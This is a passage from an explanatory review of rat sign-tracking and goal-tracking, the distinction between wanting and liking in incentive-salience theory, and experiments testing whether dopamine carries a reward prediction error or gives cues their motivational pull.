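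Hughson and colleagues argue that the nose-poke test underestimates how much sign-trackers want the lever, because a rat can't poke its nose into a hole while it is gnawing the lever. They therefore added lever contacts during the test to the count of extra pokes, and the approach score then accounted for 19% of the variation. The argument is reasonable, but a rat that gnawed the lever in training will probably gnaw it in the test, so part of the improvement comes from measuring the same behaviour twice, which the original test avoided.

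The average difference between the groups is well established, but the approach score poorly predicts how hard any one rat will work. Across all the rats in the large experiment, the hole that produced the lever drew about 97 pokes and the other hole about 40. Hughson and colleagues conclude that the lever was rewarding for every group, including goal-trackers.

### What shifts the proportions

Part of the difference is inherited. Flagel and others studied two lines of rats, one bred to run around a lot in an unfamiliar place and the other to run around little. Almost all rats of the active line are sign-trackers, and almost all of the inactive line are goal-trackers. Even without lever training, the lines also differ in impulsivity and in their response to drug cues, so the training cannot have created those differences.

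In rats that have not been selectively bred, restlessness has little to do with sign-tracking. Among the 1,598 rats, the approach score accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much they ran around. The two traits may have ended up together in the selected line by chance. Selection for other traits can favor goal-tracking instead. Rats bred to prefer alcohol pressed the lever less and visited the cup more than a line bred not to prefer it, according to *Alcohol-Preferring Rats Show Goal Oriented Behaviour to Food Incentives* (2015).

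Early life also affects whether a rat tracks the sign or the goal. Meyer and colleagues cite experiments in which adversity before weaning produced more sign-trackers. Rats that lived alone after weaning were also more likely to track the sign, while rats that grew up in large, varied enclosures were more likely to track the goal.

Some of this variation comes from the suppliers. The Michigan group found that the balance of sign-trackers and goal-trackers could differ considerably between suppliers, and even between batches from the same one. *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior* (Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) examined this among male Sprague-Dawley rats from different vendors and colonies. The causes could be genetic, since separate colonies drift apart, or they could be differences in when suppliers wean the rats and how they handle and ship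 them. The figures of 35%, 35% and 30% therefore describe the rats that one laboratory bought between 2004 and 2010, and another laboratory's figures may well differ.

#### Sex

For a long time, most of these experiments used only males. In the large 2019 sample, females were clearly more drawn to the lever than males. *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction in Lister Hooded rats, another strain, though with only 24 females.

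| Rats | Sign-trackers | Intermediates | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughson and colleagues, 799 females | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Hughson and colleagues, 799 males | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis*, 24 females | 46% | 38% | 17% |
| *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis*, 95 males | 23% | 27% | 49% |

*Sex-associated differences in incentive salience and drinking behaviour* (Hakus, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme sex difference in a small group of Wistar rats tested repeatedly. Most of the females were sign-trackers, and none was ever a goal-tracker. *Toward a Translational Model of Sex‐Associated Pavlovian Phenotypes* (Degni and Garofalo, 2025) reports a similar but modest sex difference in where people look while they wait for a reward.

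Females are more active in general, and in the 2019 experiment they visited the cup more often between trials. Hughson and colleagues doubt that greater activity explains the whole difference, because the score compares responses to the lever with responses to the cup, and extra activity should raise both.

The sex difference may also depend on when in training it is measured. In *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* (2025), rats of a fourth strain were trained for twelve days. Males and females scored alike at first, females scored higher on the eighth and ninth days, and the difference was gone by the last day.

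#### The form of the cue

Replacing the lever with a tone turns every rat into a goal-tracker, a more complete effect than any inherited or early influence has. Difficulty locating the sound doesn't fully explain this, because rats seldom approach a sound even when they can tell where it comes from.

Meyer and colleagues also presented a lever and a tone together before food, and then tested each separately. The lever was a much better reward for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers. The tone sent both groups to the food cup, and both worked equally hard to hear it, so the goal-trackers had come to want the tone about as much as the sign-trackers did.

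### Types, a continuum or a product of the procedure

Meyer and colleagues hold that the score reflects a lasting psychological trait, the tendency to attribute incentive salience to reward cues. On this view, gnawing the lever is only one expression of the trait, and a rat still has the trait even when training, such as with a tone, gives no chance to express it.

Rats may differ in how strongly they sign-track without falling into distinct types, so "sign-tracker" is best read as a relative term, like "tall". About a third of rats are classed as intermediates, but which rats fall into that group depends on the cut-off the experimenter chooses. *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* (Iliescu, Hall and colleagues, 2018) describes the behaviour as varying continuously across a group of rats, and the review *When cues take the wheel* (2026) also treats sign-tracking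 and goal-tracking as positions on a continuum.

The evidence is mixed on whether sign-tracking and goal-tracking are stable traits. The Michigan group trained some rats for up to 22 days, and the sign-trackers and goal-trackers remained distinct. Hakus and colleagues retested their rats over many months, and every rat that began as a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker stayed one. But in the twelve-day experiment, the rats that began as goal-trackers or intermediates gradually shifted towards approaching the lever. *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience* (2016), which used alcohol as the reward and 24 training sessions, describes a group of rats that would have counted as goal-trackers after ten sessions but ended as sign-trackers. By then they also worked as hard for the lever as rats that had approached it from the start. Some rats seem to be partway through a change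 on the fifth day of training.

#### One rat, two levers

A trait should also show up with more than one cue. In *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave 32 male rats two levers, one on each side of a single food cup. One lever came before a food pellet and the other before sugar water. After 12 days each rat responded consistently to each lever, and its preference for lever or cup on one pair of days correlated at about 0.9 with its preference on the next pair. The correlation between the two levers was close to zero, so a rat that gnawed the pellet lever was about as likely as any other to gnaw the sugar-water lever.

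This is the most serious evidence against a general trait, but it has two weaknesses. Each rat always had the same food on the same side, so some rats may have been responding to a favourite side rather than to the food. The sample was also only 32 rats, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.35. The experiment rules out a strong general tendency to sign-track, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

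A weak tendency would fit the other results fairly well. It would explain why rats that go to a food lever also respond more, on average, to cocaine cues, which a preference tied to one particular food would not easily explain. It would also explain why the approach score predicted so little about nose-poking in the largest sample. Whether a rat is labelled a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker would then depend partly on the rat and partly on the cue, the reward and the amount of training.

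Iliescu and colleagues trained 16 female rats with one lever that came before food and one that did not, then swapped the levers' roles. Over the next two days, both sign-trackers and goal-trackers quickly adjusted their visits to the food cup, but their lever-pressing hardly changed. The researchers conclude that every rat learns in two ways at once. It forms a link between the lever and the food, which leads it to the cup, and a habit that is slower to change, which leads it to the lever. On this account, individuals differ in the balance between the two. Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu (2020) propose in *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses* that the form of the response depends on how salient the cue is to that animal compared with the reward.

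Patitucci and colleagues asked whether this balance comes from how much each rat enjoys the reward. Rats lick in bursts, and they make more licks per burst when a solution tastes better, regardless of how much they drink in total. In a second experiment with 16 rats, those with longer bursts for sugar water tended to favour the cup when a lever signalled the sugar water, and those that favoured the lever had shorter bursts. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.69, depending on how long a pause had to be to count as the end of a burst. A correlation in so few rats cannot establish that enjoying the sugar makes a rat go to the cup, but it is evidence against the assumption that a rat gnaws the lever because it enjoys the food more than other rats do.

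## Wanting a reward and liking it

If the rats that gnaw the lever are not the ones that enjoy the food most, something other than enjoyment must draw them to the lever. Since 1989, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, have been developing a theory that "wanting" a reward and "liking" it are separate processes in the brain. On this theory, an animal can come to want a cue without getting pleasure from it.

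In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Roy Wise had found that animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food, much as undrugged animals do when the food stops coming. He concluded that the food no longer gave them pleasure. Robinson and Berridge believed this too, until their own experiments with rats contradicted it (*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, 2024).

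Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, divide reward into three parts: enjoying the reward when it arrives, learning which events come before it, and attributing incentive salience to the reward and its cues. They argue that only the last needs dopamine. The three normally occur together, as when a hungry rat likes food, learns what precedes it and goes after it. To study them separately, an experimenter needs a measure of pleasure that does not depend on the animal seeking anything.

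### Measuring pleasure from a rat's face

Researchers usually judge how good a reward is by how much of it an animal eats, how often the animal chooses it or how hard the animal works for it. The animal has to want the reward to do any of these things. The *taste reactivity* test removes that requirement by putting the taste directly into the animal's mouth. The experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside a rat's cheek, runs in a small amount of liquid and films the rat's face from below.

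Rats respond to sugar by sticking out their tongues, either rhythmically or to the side, and by licking their paws. They respond to bitter quinine by gaping, shaking their heads, rubbing their chins and flailing their forelimbs. Observers count these movements in slow-motion video and treat rhythmic mouth movements as neutral, because rats make them to good and bad tastes alike. Apes and monkeys also react differently to sweet and bitter tastes, as do human babies on the day they are born.

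The number of licks in a burst, the measure of enjoyment in the previous section, is less direct. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a review of the brain systems behind eating, points out that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink before anyone can count its licks. Lick patterns may therefore partly reflect how much the rat wants the drink.

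The main evidence that the facial reactions track pleasure is that they change under the same conditions as people's ratings. Sweet things taste better to hungry people, and hungry rats make more positive reactions to sugar. People who fall ill after eating something often find it disgusting later, and rats start to gape at a sweet taste that came before sickness.

Some critics regard the reactions as simple reflexes. The brainstem can produce the movements by itself, but a rat whose brainstem has lost contact with the forebrain no longer learns to gape at a taste that made it ill. This suggests that the forebrain helps determine which reaction appears in an intact rat. Wise objected instead that the test only measures whether an animal accepts or rejects food. Berridge and Robinson reply with an experiment on salt-deprived rats that had damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.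 Unlike other salt-deprived rats, these rats did not drink more salt water, but their facial reactions to salt still became more positive, as they normally would.

Showing that a rat feels anything is much harder. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that only a verbal report is good evidence of one, and that animals may react without feeling. Berridge replies in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. But Berridge and Robinson do not claim that the test measures conscious pleasure. Babies born without most of the forebrain make the same faces, and almost certainly feel nothing. Berridge and Robinson therefore put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the brain's evaluation of a taste, which normally produces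 conscious pleasure but can occur without it.

People's reports of what they feel fit the distinction between wanting and liking. According to Berridge, drugs or diets that reduce dopamine's effects lower people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not of how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not make healthy people report more pleasure.

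### Changing one without the other

Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine cells in rats. They reported results only for the 12 rats that refused all food from the operation until the tests ended 17 days later. They kept these rats alive by feeding them through a tube. On average, the rats had lost 90% of their dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two regions deep in the forebrain. Three had lost over 99% in both.

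These rats made as many positive reactions to sugar and gaped at quinine as often as healthy rats did. They also made more positive reactions to a strong sugar solution than to a weak one. In a second experiment, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them a sweet drink followed by an injection that made them sick. After three pairings, the rats reacted to the drink with disgust, as healthy rats did. So they could still learn about tastes, and their forebrains could still influence their facial reactions.

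The rats were physically able to eat, since rats with this kind of damage can still walk, chew, swallow and groom themselves. Heck and colleagues describe a similar problem in mice that cannot make dopamine because of a genetic change. These mice would starve while surrounded by food if they were not given L-DOPA every day, yet they climb the walls of their cages easily. When someone helps them to eat, they take normal amounts and prefer sugar to less tasty food.

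The toxin experiment is good evidence that a sweet taste can please a rat that has almost no dopamine. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the rats only learned to dislike something. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that they did not test whether such rats could learn to like a new taste. They also caution that dopamine may normally contribute to pleasure or learning even if neither depends on it.

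If the theory is right, raising dopamine should increase wanting but not liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used an electrode to stimulate rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. The rats ate eagerly while the current was on, but their reactions to sweet tastes became no more positive and, if anything, more negative. The current affects many brain systems besides dopamine, so this result does not show that dopamine was the cause.

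*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes a more selective, genetic experiment on mice with 70% more dopamine than normal at the junctions between nerve cells. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and went more directly to a sweet reward at the end. When they tasted sugar, they didn't make more positive facial expressions than ordinary mice. But they also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so some of their advantage may have come from better learning rather than stronger wanting.

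Drugs that act on the brain's opioid system do increase liking. When experimenters put morphine into part of the nucleus accumbens, rats react more positively to sweet tastes and also eat more. Berridge (2009), in *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*, describes the sites that produce this effect as "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and in a connected region, the ventral pallidum. Because opioids increase eating as well as liking, they do not change liking alone in the way that dopamine changes wanting alone. The clearest case of liking without wanting is still the rat that has lost its dopamine.

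#### Is it wanting or willingness to make an effort?

The psychologist John Salamone questioned the pleasure theory of dopamine at about the same time as Berridge and Robinson, but drew a different conclusion. In one experiment, rats could climb a barrier to reach a large amount of food or walk freely to a small amount. Rats with less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens tended to switch from the large amount to the small one. *Putting desire on a budget* notes that Salamone also found that changing rats' dopamine does not change which food they prefer when they can eat freely. If dopamine made good food more attractive, changing it might be expected to alter their preference even when the food takes no effort to get. Salamone's results suggest that dopamine affects how much effort an animal will make.

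Many results that support the wanting theory also fit this account. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that animals with extra dopamine receptors of one type are less willing to work for a reward, although they like it as much as before. They might want the reward less or mind the work more.

Berridge and Robinson cite an experiment in which drinking took hardly any effort. Dopamine-blocking drugs did not reduce how much sugar solution rat pups swallowed when it ran straight into their mouths, but they did reduce drinking when the pups lay in the solution and only had to lower their heads to lap it up. On the wanting account, a pup has to want the solution anew each time it returns to it. A defender of the effort account could answer that even lowering the head takes some effort, so the experiment does not rule that account out.

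Salamone's account explains the choice between the two amounts of food well, but it is less helpful for sign-tracking. Greater willingness to work does not explain why a rat works on a lever that brings it nothing. Something also has to make the lever attractive. The two accounts are compatible if dopamine adds to the attraction that an animal weighs against the effort of acting.

Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking need separate explanations. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes that genes specify certain things as rewards, or that an animal learns to treat them as rewards. The same specification makes the animal work for the reward and produces an emotion when it arrives. This would be a simpler account, and it explains why wanting and liking usually go together. But two processes with a common origin can still depend on different brain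 chemicals, so the theory does not rule out evidence that wanting and liking can separate. Rolls also accepts that dopamine controls the learned approach to reward cues.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

If an animal's attraction to a cue is a record of past rewards, a cue that has only ever come before something disgusting should never be attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting*", tested this with 12 female rats. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not Berridge's long-standing collaborator Terry Robinson.)

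One lever, paired with a sound, signalled a squirt of very salty water into the rat's mouth. The water contained 9% salt, about three times as much as seawater, and rats gape when they taste it. A second lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, signalled a squirt of sugar water. A third lever signalled nothing. The liquids came through a tube in the cheek, so nothing the rats did affected whether they received them.

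The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall while it was extended. This continued through at least 50 pairings.

The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that together imitate a severe shortage of sodium, the part of salt that the body needs. The rats had never experienced such a shortage. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without the liquid, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

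The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. After that first time, every rat stayed within eight centimetres of it. One rat had gone to the right part of the wall even before the lever came out. The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so they had not simply become more active or more interested in levers.

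In the second half of the session, the salty water again followed its lever. The rats now made about 40 times as many positive facial reactions to it as before, and less than half as many negative ones. Tasting the salt as pleasant did not make the lever more attractive than it already was.

The rats then had free access to salt for five days, and their sodium returned to normal. When the lever appeared again without any liquid, it had lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the previous test. They did not go back to avoiding the lever completely, perhaps because they had by then experienced the salt as pleasant several times.

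#### What changed in the rats

Robinson and Berridge conclude from this result that the lever reminded the rats of the taste of salt, and that the brain then valued this taste according to the body's present need, so how attractive the lever was got worked out afresh when it appeared. A cached value cannot explain the result, because everything the rats had stored about the salt lever was bad, and they would have had to taste the salt again to correct it. Knowing that the lever leads to salt is not enough either, if the rat can only value salt by remembering how it tasted last time.

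The rats may have already learned that mild saltiness is good, since ordinary rat food contains a little salt and they could have been slightly short of sodium at some point. Robinson and Berridge also note that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. Neither explains why they had avoided this lever until the day before.

The experimenters stained the brains of separate rats for Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after being active. Fos rose most when rats in need of sodium also saw the salt lever. In part of the nucleus accumbens, it reached about 17 times its normal level. Sodium shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. This fits the idea that the cue and the state of the body combine to produce wanting. But the experimenters did not measure or block dopamine, so the experiment does not show that dopamine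 caused the change.

The experiment also separates wanting from liking less clearly than the paper's title might suggest. Towards the end of each lever presentation, more than 80% of the rats made positive facial reactions, as if they could already taste something pleasant. The rats therefore came to want and to like at the same time. The experiment does show that neither depended on past pleasure from the salt.

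#### Why goal-trackers changed too

Three-quarters of the rats had earlier been tested with a lever and food pellets to identify them as sign-trackers or goal-trackers. When they needed sodium, both types approached the salt lever equally readily. Both had also approached the sugar lever during training.

Whether a rat approaches a lever seems to depend on what else it could approach. In the ordinary procedure, a goal-tracker can go to the food cup. Here the liquid arrived in the rat's mouth, and the lever was the only object connected with it. Researchers often describe goal-trackers as rats for which a lever is only a piece of information, but if these rats had been unable to find a lever attractive, they would have expected the salt and stayed where they were.

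All rats may therefore be able to attribute incentive salience to a lever, while the ordinary test measures where they direct it. This would fit the finding that even goal-trackers in the sample of 1,598 rats worked to see the lever. But the experiment compared only about nine rats, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

### When an animal has to taste the reward first

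Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have found that rats often fail to do what the rats in the salt experiment did. Balleine's full rats, for example, went on pressing a lever for food they had eaten only while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine found the same with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for dry pellets. When the rats were then made thirsty and neither action produced anything, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before the test did favour the lever.

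Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. When a rat's motivational state changes, it has to taste a reward in the new state before it changes how hard it works for that reward. The tasting can happen somewhere else, with no lever or chain present. When the rat returns, it works more for that reward and not for others, so it must already have known which action leads to which outcome but lacked up-to-date knowledge of the outcome's value.

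The rats in the salt experiment did not need such a taste. One explanation is that they were responding to a cue, whereas Dickinson and Balleine measured an action their rats had learned to perform to get food. They arranged their experiments so that the surroundings signalled both foods equally, which kept cues from guiding the rats towards one food over the other.

Balleine saw both patterns in the same animals in 1992. Rats that had trained while hungry and kept pressing the lever when full seldom pushed open the flap in front of the food. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when hungry but went to the flap often. A change in hunger immediately affected how often the rats approached the place where food arrives, but not how often they pressed the lever.

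A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows how a cue can make an animal seem to have revalued an action. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while others pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and stopped delivering both liquids. The two groups pressed equally often, although only one had ever earned salt by pressing. Their pressing did depend on their need for sodium and on how often they had tasted the salt water. The chamber had probably become a cue for salt that made the rats do more of whatever they had learned to do there.

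Dopamine also affects the two kinds of value differently. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (2011), experimenters gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Under the drug, a cue for sugar no longer drew the rats to the place where sugar arrived or made them work harder. In a second experiment, the rats tasted sugar under the drug while hungrier than they had been in training. They enjoyed it more than before, as undrugged rats do, and worked harder for it once the drug had worn off. So they had learned sugar's new value by tasting it, even with their dopamine receptors blocked.

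Both accounts can therefore be right, since the pull of a cue can change as soon as the body's needs do, at least for salt, while the value of an action often depends on what the animal last experienced. But the important difference may not be between cues and actions. In the salt experiment, the reward came straight after the lever, whereas a rat that presses for food still has to walk to the food and eat it. The flap is also closer to the food than the lever is. An animal's needs may immediately affect whatever is about to bring the reward, whether a cue or an action, but affect earlier steps only after the animal has tasted the reward again.

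### "Wanting" and considered desire

When people say they want something, they usually mean that they have a goal in mind and think it would be good to reach it. Someone may want to finish a degree or eat less sugar without any cue present, and may weigh this against other goals. Dickinson and Balleine study a simpler form of such desire in rats. They hold that an animal desires an outcome when it acts because it values the outcome and knows that the action leads to it.

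"Wanting" requires neither a belief that an action will bring the reward nor a memory of enjoying it. A cue triggers "wanting", often briefly, and its strength depends on the reward that has followed the cue and on the animal's state. The rats that gnawed the salt lever did not have to believe that gnawing would bring salt, and they had no memory of enjoying salt. According to Berridge, "wanting" usually adds urgency to a desire that a person already has. For example, a hungry person who has decided to have lunch walks faster on smelling food.

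Wanting and liking can also occur separately. In a study described in Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The dose produced no feeling they could report and no measurable change in their hearts or blood pressure.

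In an example from Berridge that does not involve drugs, experimenters showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. The faces did not change how people rated their mood. But thirsty people poured and drank more, and were willing to pay more, after happy faces than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. People who were not thirsty showed no such effects, so here too a passing signal and a bodily need combined to change how much people wanted the drink.

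These studies show that people can be moved towards a reward without being aware of it. Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction concerns a related but more serious conflict, in which people want something against their better judgement. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes some people "want" the drug more, even when they like it no more than before and sincerely wish to stop.

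## What dopamine contributes: prediction error or motivational pull

Dopamine cells fire in a brief burst when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. Once the animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, the burst usually moves to the cue and the response to the reward shrinks. Neuroscientists broadly agree that this shift happens but disagree about what it does.

According to the *prediction-error hypothesis*, the dopamine burst is a teaching signal that carries the reward prediction error, which the brain uses to correct the value of whatever came before. According to the *incentive-salience hypothesis*, which Berridge and Robinson defend, the burst makes the cue attractive, and an animal can learn what the cue predicts without the burst.

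In most experiments the two hypotheses predict the same result, because an animal that learns what a cue predicts usually comes to want the cue as well. Comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers can separate the hypotheses, because both groups learn that the lever comes before the pellet, but the lever attracts sign-trackers much more. The dopamine response to the lever should grow equally in both groups if it reflects how well the rat predicts food, but more in sign-trackers if it reflects the lever's attraction.

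### Recording dopamine in sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) made this comparison in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*. They mainly used the two bred lines described earlier, the active line (nearly all sign-trackers) and the inactive line (nearly all goal-trackers). Ten rats from each line had 12 sessions with the lever and pellets. The two lines learned their different responses at similar rates.

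The experimenters then measured dopamine in the core, or inner part, of the nucleus accumbens in five other rats of each line. They implanted a carbon fibre and swept a voltage across it ten times a second. Dopamine touching the fibre gives up electrons, and the resulting current shows how much is there. They recorded six sessions of 25 trials.

In the sign-trackers, the lever triggered more dopamine release as training went on, and the pellet triggered less. In the goal-trackers, both triggered dopamine release throughout, and neither response changed reliably.

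This difference could have come from the breeding. Even before training, the active line had more frequent spontaneous bursts of dopamine and released more dopamine in response to food. The experimenters therefore repeated the recordings in ordinary rats from a supplier, whose dopamine responses to food were similar at the start. Six became sign-trackers and five became goal-trackers, and the same two patterns appeared. The patterns persisted in the rats that were given four extra sessions.

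In the last part of the study, bred rats received flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, before each of their first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both lever-directed and cup-directed behaviour. Before the eighth session, every rat received salt water instead. The goal-trackers now went to the cup as readily as goal-trackers that had never had the drug, so they had been learning during the earlier sessions even though the drug suppressed their behaviour. The sign-trackers still did not approach the lever normally.

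The P values in the table give the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Test | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Bred rats: lever signal grows more than in rats given unpaired levers and pellets | Yes (5 rats, P = 0.003) | No reliable difference (5 rats, P = 0.46) |
| Bred rats: lever and pellet signals move apart over six sessions | Yes (P = 0.0006) | No reliable change (P = 0.92) |
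| Ordinary rats: lever and pellet signals move apart | Yes (6 rats, P = 0.002) | No reliable change (5 rats, P = 0.72) |
| Drug-free session after seven sessions on flupenthixol, compared with undrugged rats | Clearly impaired (22 drugged, 10 undrugged, P ≤ 0.01) | No reliable difference (16 drugged, 10 undrugged, P ≥ 0.6) |

The results from goal-trackers are a serious problem for the idea that all learning to predict reward depends on dopamine. Their visits to the cup showed that they expected the pellet, so its arrival should have produced a smaller prediction error and less dopamine release, but the pellet kept triggering as much dopamine release as before. They also learned while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors.

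With five rats in a group, failing to find an effect is weak evidence by itself that there is none. Comparing the groups directly gives stronger evidence. The dopamine response to the lever rose more steeply across trials in the bred sign-trackers than in the bred goal-trackers (P = 0.005).

In the drug experiment, sign-trackers given the drug did not learn to approach either the lever or the cup, so their behaviour didn't show whether they had learned that the lever predicted reward. The drug may have kept them from finding the lever attractive, or from learning about it at all. The experiment shows that goal-trackers can learn a prediction without normal dopamine signalling, but it leaves open whether sign-trackers can.

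The recordings from the sign-trackers also look just like a prediction error. Incentive salience explains why the lever signal grew, but not why the pellet signal shrank. Flagel and colleagues conclude that dopamine carries a prediction error in the core of sign-trackers, and that it supports the kind of learning that makes a cue attractive.

### Blocking dopamine after training

If dopamine only drives learning, blocking it in a fully trained rat should have no immediate effect. In *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, Saunders and Robinson (2012) trained 42 rats for eight days and then injected the dopamine blocker flupenthixol directly into the core. This avoided the general sluggishness that had made the results of injections into the body hard to interpret.

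At the highest dose, sign-trackers went first to the lever on 43% of trials, down from 97%. Goal-trackers went first to the cup on 70%, down from 78%. When intermediate rats visited both in one trial, they normally went to the lever first, but under the drug they tended to go to the cup first.

When sign-trackers were tested ten minutes after the injection, they seemed to lose interest in the lever gradually. The prediction-error hypothesis could explain this, because blocking dopamine might work like withholding the pellet, lowering the lever's value a little on each trial. But the drug may also have needed time to act, so Saunders and Robinson tested another 11 sign-trackers 35 minutes after the injection. These rats largely ignored the lever from the first trial, so the drug had reduced its pull before they could learn anything new about it. By contrast, when the same rats later had sessions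 without pellets, they began by pressing as much as usual and slowed down over the session.

The rats still remembered what the lever meant. In video of eight sign-trackers, they turned towards it on more than 90% of trials with or without the drug. But they approached it less often on the drug, even when observers counted approaches without a press, so the effort of pressing it cannot explain the result.

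Dopamine also affects what a cue makes an animal do away from the cue itself. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* reports a Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer test in which experimenters suppressed rats' dopamine cells. A sound that signalled food then prompted less lever pressing, but it still sent the rats to check the food cup. Since the cue was a sound, the split between wanting and retrieving does not depend on the cue being a lever that rats can gnaw.

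### Levers and clicks

Comparisons of sign-trackers with goal-trackers may reflect other differences between the animals. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) instead used the cue to determine which response rats learned. They trained some rats with a lever, which rats tend to approach, and others with a click, which prompts them to go to the food cup. During training, they gave the rats drugs that block one or both of the main families of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2.

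Learning to approach the lever required both D1 and D2 dopamine receptors, but learning to go to the cup after the click required only D1. Roughley and Killcross suggest that D1 receptors support Pavlovian learning in general, perhaps by responding to prediction errors, while D2 receptors contribute more to motivation.

If they are right, learning a prediction does need dopamine, at least for some cues. This is hard to reconcile with the goal-tracker result, because flupenthixol blocks both families of dopamine receptor and the drugged rats still learned. The experiments used different drugs, doses and cues, and any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

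Singer, Bryan and colleagues (2016), in *The sensory features of a food cue influence its ability to act*, report that a food cue's sensory features affect both its motivational pull and how much dopamine it releases in the nucleus accumbens core. A difference in dopamine between two cues may therefore come from their sensory features rather than from how well the animal has learned what each one predicts.

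### Dopamine at the cue and at the food

A drug lasts through the whole session, so it can't show whether dopamine matters when the lever comes out or when the pellet arrives. Experimenters can test each moment separately with *optogenetics*, in which they use a virus to give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein, then switch those cells on or off with a laser.

Iglesias, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibition of dopamine neurons prevents incentive value encoding of a reward cue*, used a laser to silence dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the accumbens with dopamine. They turned the laser on for the eight seconds of each lever presentation in the first three sessions and left it off in the next three. Ten rats had the light-sensitive protein that allows the laser to silence these cells, and seven control rats received the laser without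 the protein.

By the third session, the control rats touched the lever much more than the silenced rats (P = 0.02, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations). The groups visited the cup about equally. Once the laser was off, the silenced rats began to sign-track at about the rate the control rats had shown at the start. They did not rush to the lever in the fourth session, which they might have done if the laser had only hidden an attraction they had already learned.

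The experiment provides weaker evidence about goal-tracking. About 84% of the rats in this colony were sign-trackers, so they made most of the cup visits. The rats whose cells were silenced also turned towards the lever less often than the control rats did (P = 0.027). Goal-trackers learn to turn towards the lever too, so silencing the cells may have impaired more than the lever's attraction.

A prediction error should matter when the food arrives, because the rat then finds out whether its expectation was right. In a 2025 experiment covered in Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, Ethan Herring, Sara Morrison and others silenced dopamine cells when the food arrived. The rats did not learn to sign-track, but their goal-tracking developed as usual. We would expect this if the dopamine burst when food arrives teaches the rat to value the lever.

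Stimulating the cells at the same moment did not make other rats learn to sign-track faster, but their progress stalled for a few days when the stimulation stopped. Morrison compares this to giving the rats a bigger reward and then taking half of it away. An ordinary pellet would then be worse than expected, so the prediction error would be negative until the rats adjusted.

*The habenula governs the attribution of incentive salience to reward predictive cues* also compared intervening at the cue with intervening at the reward, by stimulating the habenula, a small region that can suppress dopamine cells. Stimulation during the cue disrupted sign-tracking more than stimulation at the reward, but both had some effect. The experimenters inferred that dopamine had fallen but did not measure it.

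One result fits none of this well. In *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning*, mice lacked a receptor that helps dopamine cells fire in bursts. They were worse at instrumental learning but learned to sign-track and goal-track normally. The remaining bursts may have been enough, or mice may depend less on bursts than rats do.

### Core and shell

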